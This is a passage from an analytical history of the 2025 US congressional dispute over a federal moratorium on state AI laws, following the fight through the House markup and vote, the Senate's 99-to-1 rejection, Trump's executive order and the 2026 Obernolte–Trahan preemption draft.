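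Republicans later conceded part of the point on children's safety. The moratorium the committee approved had no exception for criminal laws. Republicans added one before the full House voted, and a committee spokesperson said it was important for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

### Medicaid and the $500 million

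Trahan also objected to the bill that contained the moratorium. The committee's health text would have required some adults on Medicaid to prove that they were working. She predicted that the paperwork would drive people off the program, and said Republicans were counting on this to pay for tax cuts. She said technology companies, by contrast, "won't have to show their work at all". Guthrie defended the work requirement by saying that it applied only to able-bodied adults without dependents.

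Trahan's contrast was a moral one, since deleting the moratorium would not have restored any Medicaid money. She also exaggerated both halves of it. She said the Medicaid cuts would take health insurance from more than 13 million people, but Pallone's opening statement attributed at least 8.6 million of the projected 13.7 million losses to the committee's bill. She overstated the moratorium's effect too, because technology companies would still have had to obey federal law and general state laws. Her comparison is strongest for audits, risk assessments and disclosures that states require only of AI, because the ban would have suspended requirements of this kind.

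Obernolte answered that the moratorium belonged in the bill because it would protect the $500 million. He said the section's main purpose was to pay for AI in government. He and Lee argued that future state rules could hinder the modernization, according to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid.

Obernolte's argument about the Commerce Department's computers could justify a much smaller ban. State AI laws would have affected the department's project mainly through its suppliers, and Congress could have exempted the systems they sold to the department from those laws. Instead, the moratorium covered every landlord who screens tenants with software, even if the software had nothing to do with the federal government. Trahan said she was willing to work with Republicans on modernization, so she was not objecting to the $500 million. Obernolte's arguments about entrepreneurs, interstate commerce and competition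 with China support a nationwide ban much better than his argument about the department's computers does.

### Democrats who accepted some preemption

Democrats disagreed about how much power the states should keep. Matsui opposed preemption at the markup. Peters objected to the ten-year term rather than to preemption itself, and some other committee Democrats also favored preemption if it adequately protected users, according to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. Senator Cantwell told Privacy Daily that the House language was "probably too broad". She wanted Congress to set national standards without blocking everything the states did. Even members of the California Legislature conceded that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable.

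Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, went furthest toward the Republican position. He signed the Colorado AI Act in 2024 but a year later supported suspending state AI laws, including Colorado's. The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* quotes a statement from his office saying he favored preempting state law "for several years" so that Congress could create "a true 50-state solution". According to Hendrix, a spokesman said Polis would prefer two to four years. Obernolte cited Polis's support at the markup.

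Polis's support for a pause is good evidence that a Democrat could favor one for reasons other than pleasing Big Tech. It is weaker evidence for the bill itself, which set a term at least twice as long as he wanted and did not require Congress to pass the national protections he hoped for. A federal moratorium would also have spared him a fight at home over Colorado's AI Act. KUNC reported that the state legislature had just failed to agree on changes to it.

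Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined Polis in signing the 2024 letter about small technology firms but disagreed with him about the moratorium. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he urged Congress to reject a "blanket and broad moratorium" and write a framework instead. As of December 2025, Polis still wanted a national framework but was encouraged that Colorado could get its own law right in 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025).

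## The moratorium's defeat in the Senate and the disputes that followed

On 21 May, a week after the markup ended, the committee's subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade held a hearing on AI regulation. Republicans had planned the hearing before the markup, and much of the prepared testimony was about Europe's AI Act, but members of both parties used the hearing to argue about the moratorium.

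### The hearing of 21 May

The written *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky* (2025) called the moratorium "a big handout to Big Tech", a phrase she did not use aloud. In the official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she called a ten-year ban "reckless" and said the right length was "zero time". Kim Schrier of Washington read Pallone's opening statement for him because he had been in the House Rules Committee all night, fighting the budget bill. His statement called the moratorium "a giant gift to Big Tech", the phrase Schakowsky had used on 12 May.

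Pallone's statement also compared the moratorium with the House AI task force's report, which Republicans had cited to support the moratorium. According to Pallone, the report said that preemption had both benefits and drawbacks, recommended a study, and advised Congress to define precisely any state laws it overrode. Guthrie had credited task force members with the moratorium's language, but by Pallone's account their report recommended a much more cautious approach. Pallone also asked who would enforce a federal AI law if Congress passed one, since the Trump administration was dismissing technical experts and weakening independent agencies.

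Trahan conceded part of the Republican case, saying everyone could agree that a patchwork of state laws was "not good for innovation, for business, or consumers". But she objected that suspending those laws would give Congress another reason to delay. Kevin Mullin of California wanted most AI legislation to be federal, but without blanket preemption. Later in the hearing, Schrier told Republicans they had the order wrong: "First pass essential national protections, and then deal with preemption." For these Democrats, the dispute was largely about whether states should have to stop regulating AI before Congress had acted.

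Obernolte wanted the states to stop first because he expected them to resist a national AI law once they had built up their own. He said states that had passed privacy laws felt "a creative ownership" of them and had become the main opponents of a national privacy law. Trahan blamed Big Tech's lobbying of Republican leaders for the failure of the 2024 privacy bill. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, reminded Democrats that their own leaders had blocked an earlier one. In 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, had declined to bring that bill to a vote because it would have overridden stronger protections in California, her home state. That episode supports Obernolte's argument and shows that industry pressure on Republicans does not fully explain the lack of a national privacy law.

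Obernolte also rejected the charge of a giveaway, repeating his argument that state laws were hardest on small companies. Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst said a company he had founded had lacked the lawyers to check its business against each state's rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that small AI companies already depended on the largest ones for computing power and access to customers. She added that many small businesses buy AI products and need protection from sellers who exaggerate what those products can do.

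According to Obernolte, Bhargava supported the moratorium with some caveats. At the hearing, Bhargava asked for a single federal framework, including some mandatory disclosures, and warned that "a complete absence of guardrails" could cause real harm. The moratorium contained no such framework. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told Obernolte much more clearly that the Chamber would support a moratorium.

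Obernolte said of the ban's length that he "would love to see this be months, not years". *House Members Spar Over 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported this as an opening for a shorter ban. But Obernolte also defended the ten-year term as a way to get everyone to negotiate, and he did not propose another length. The House voted the next day on a text that still included the ten-year term.

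### Passage in the House by one vote

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat who did not sit on Energy and Commerce, tried to remove the moratorium before the bill reached the floor. The Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the full House may consider, rejected her effort, IAPP reported. The committee then approved a closed rule 8 to 4, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 1* (2025). A closed rule bars floor amendments, so the full House never voted on the moratorium separately.

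Republicans had meanwhile added the exception for state laws that impose criminal penalties and reworded the ban to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". The commerce wording tied the ban more closely to Congress's constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, but it probably exempted few products, since companies sell most software across state lines.

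The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium. "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security," she said, according to MeriTalk. If she had voted no and nobody else had changed sides, the bill would have failed by one vote, though Republican leaders might have found another vote or dropped the moratorium to keep hers. Her admission is good evidence that a yes vote on the bill did not always mean support for the moratorium.

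### Matsui's letters and the broadband condition

On 5 June Matsui and a group of California colleagues asked Senate leaders in a letter to remove the moratorium. Her office published it as *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The letter made several points that Democrats had not emphasized at the markup. The ban would also have limited the rules that states set for their own use of AI, so a state might have been unable to require safeguards in software it bought for public schools. Under the new criminal exception, a state that wanted to address a harm from AI would have had to make it a crime, even where a fine, a court order or a lawsuit would have been a better remedy.

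In the letter, Matsui also disputed the claim that the moratorium protected the Commerce Department's $500 million. She wrote that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause already bars states from regulating the federal government, so their AI laws could not restrict the department's computers. This refutes the direct version of the Republican argument, but Matsui did not address the indirect version, that state laws might lead companies to charge the government more for AI tools or never to build them. Guthrie had made that argument in a statement that John Joyce of Pennsylvania read at the hearing.

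The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, released its own text the same day. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that the text dropped the outright ban and instead offered $500 million for AI infrastructure, with a state's share conditional on pausing its AI regulation. A state could have kept enforcing its laws by giving up the money.

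The amount of money at stake was also disputed. The new $500 million was to go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which already had $42.45 billion for extending high-speed internet. On 12 June, Matsui and three other Democrats, including Troy Carter and Greg Landsman from Energy and Commerce, led 27 lawmakers in a second letter to Senate leaders, *Matsui, McClain Delaney, Landsman, Carter Urge Senate Leadership to Strike Provision* (2025). They argued that the administration could use the condition to take back broadband money it had already awarded. On that reading, the states stood to lose about 85 times as much as the new funding alone, and few could have afforded to refuse the condition.

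The letter said the condition "plainly violates the Byrd rule". The Senate parliamentarian eventually disagreed and advised that it could stay in the bill as long as it applied only to the new $500 million. Linking the ban to a grant had solved the House text's procedural problem but made the ban optional. Opponents now had to defeat the condition by a vote.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise and the vote of 99 to 1

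Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had doubted the moratorium since May. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians' voices and likenesses from AI imitation. At a Senate hearing on deepfakes, she said "we can't call for a moratorium" until Congress has passed a federal law that preempts the states, according to IAPP. Schrier had raised the same objection in the House.

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the pause to five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that condition to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect, since almost any rule about AI imposes some burden on it. Critics objected at once, and the next day Blackburn withdrew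 her support, saying the language would still let Big Tech exploit children and artists.

Blackburn then offered an amendment to remove the provision, and the Senate adopted it early on 1 July by 99 to 1. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. The House accepted the Senate's version of the budget bill two days later, and President Trump signed it on 4 July without any limit on state AI laws.

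The margin exaggerates how much the Senate opposed preemption. Cruz had not changed his mind about state AI laws. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, Republicans who favored a pause could see they would lose and had little reason to vote for an unpopular provision. The vote shows that almost no senator was willing to defend this version in public.

### Who defeated the moratorium

Democrats and the independents who sat with them held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to pass an amendment. Republican opponents of the moratorium had unusual leverage that night because their leaders could lose only three Republican votes on the whole budget bill, with the vice president breaking a tie. Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already announced that they would vote no, so the leaders could hardly risk losing Blackburn or anyone else over a provision worth $500 million.

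Those Republicans faced pressure from several groups. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had signed a letter against the moratorium. Sanders credited Blackburn with "leading the charge" and called the result a win for Republican governors. Kathy Castor of Florida noted at the House hearing that forty state attorneys general had written to Congress in May. Matsui counted more than 140 consumer, online safety and civil rights groups among the opponents.

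Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to senators. They included Megan Garcia of Florida, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Castor, Darren Soto and Kak had discussed his death at the hearing on 21 May.

The evidence that the committee's Democrats influenced the Senate is weaker. They opposed the moratorium early, put their objections on record and sent two letters to Senate leaders. Blackburn later used some of the same arguments, but Tennessee's law gave her her own reason to oppose it, and Sanders gave the credit to Republicans. Many of the outside groups had acted before the committee voted. The hearing record includes a 12 May statement by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and 13 May letters from the National Conference of State Legislatures and the youth-led AI safety group Encode.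 The Democrats and these groups probably reinforced each other, so the effect of Pallone's amendment would be hard to separate from that of the wider campaign.

### The defense bill and Trump's executive order

Republicans tried again in November 2025, this time through the defense bill. Congress passes one every year, so it is an attractive place for a provision that might not pass alone. Unlike a reconciliation bill, though, it normally needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes.

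*US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws* (Miller, 2025) reported that Pallone said at a hearing on chatbots that month that he saw "no reason for Congress to stop states" from dealing with AI's harms while it had not acted itself. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) formally opposed putting preemption or a moratorium in the defense bill. The caucus counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted or enacted that year.

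Matsui led more than 80 colleagues in another letter on 26 November, *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025). They argued, as she had in her June letter, that clear rules help innovation because people are more willing to use technology they trust. They also opposed an executive order the White House was preparing. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, but Trump signed the order on 11 December.

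The order told federal agencies to act against state AI laws, mostly by 11 March 2026, but it could not cancel those laws itself, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to override them. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, only the Justice Department met that deadline. On 9 January it set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, including any that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". These lawsuits have to defeat state laws one at a time, whereas the moratorium would have stopped enforcement in every state at once.

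Supporters outside government also kept pressing Congress, but for a narrower measure than the one the House had passed. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, dated 28 January 2026, a group of organizations asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws while it developed a national framework. In March, the White House published its own framework for legislation, again calling for federal law to override state AI rules.

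The dispute also reached the committee's work on children's online safety, where Republicans wanted a national law that would override state ones. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) for a subcommittee markup on 11 December, Yvette Clarke accused Republicans of pretending to protect children while considering a moratorium on state AI laws. The full committee took up nine bills on 5 March 2026. Pallone said in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) that months of "aggressive bipartisan talks" with Guthrie had failed and that Republicans were going ahead with partisan bills.

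### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026 Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with Trahan, who had called his moratorium the biggest gift in the tech industry's history. The four other sponsors included Scott Peters, who had objected to the length of the 2025 ban. Trahan and Peters had both spoken for Pallone's amendment in May 2025, but Pallone did not sponsor the new draft.

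The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It exempted laws on how people use or deploy AI, so states could still have regulated a landlord's screening software or an insurer's automated denials, which the 2025 moratorium might have prevented. The draft would have affected existing state laws as well as new ones, although Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described it as a bar on new laws. A document from Trahan's office listed California's training-data law and part of the state's law on watermarking AI content among those the draft would override.

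Unlike the moratorium, the draft contained federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits twice a year. A catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost a company up to $1 million a day. These rules would have replaced California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models, but state attorneys general could still have enforced the new rules.

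Trahan's position had changed less than her partnership with Obernolte suggests. In 2025 she accepted that differing state laws were a problem but objected to suspending them with no federal protections in return. The draft offered some protections, but her former allies thought they were not enough to justify preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had also called the 2025 moratorium a giveaway, said the new preemption would be a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn existing state protections into a ceiling and leave states unable to respond to new harms. His group ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating", much as Trahan had described the moratorium.

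House Democrats were divided too. A party commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft the day it was released, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu, who had led the 2024 task force with Obernolte, later said the commission was speaking only for itself, not for party leaders. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said she had not built a consensus, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The commission planned to give House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year.

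Republican leaders did not adopt the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to Guthrie's committee rather than Obernolte for a bill. That same month, Pallone called for a moratorium on new data centers, which was unrelated to state AI laws.

### Federal proposals after June 2026

In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which put the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports in a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

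McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, though not necessarily ready to act quickly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Democrats then made gains in the November midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thought the new Congress might pass a federal standard.
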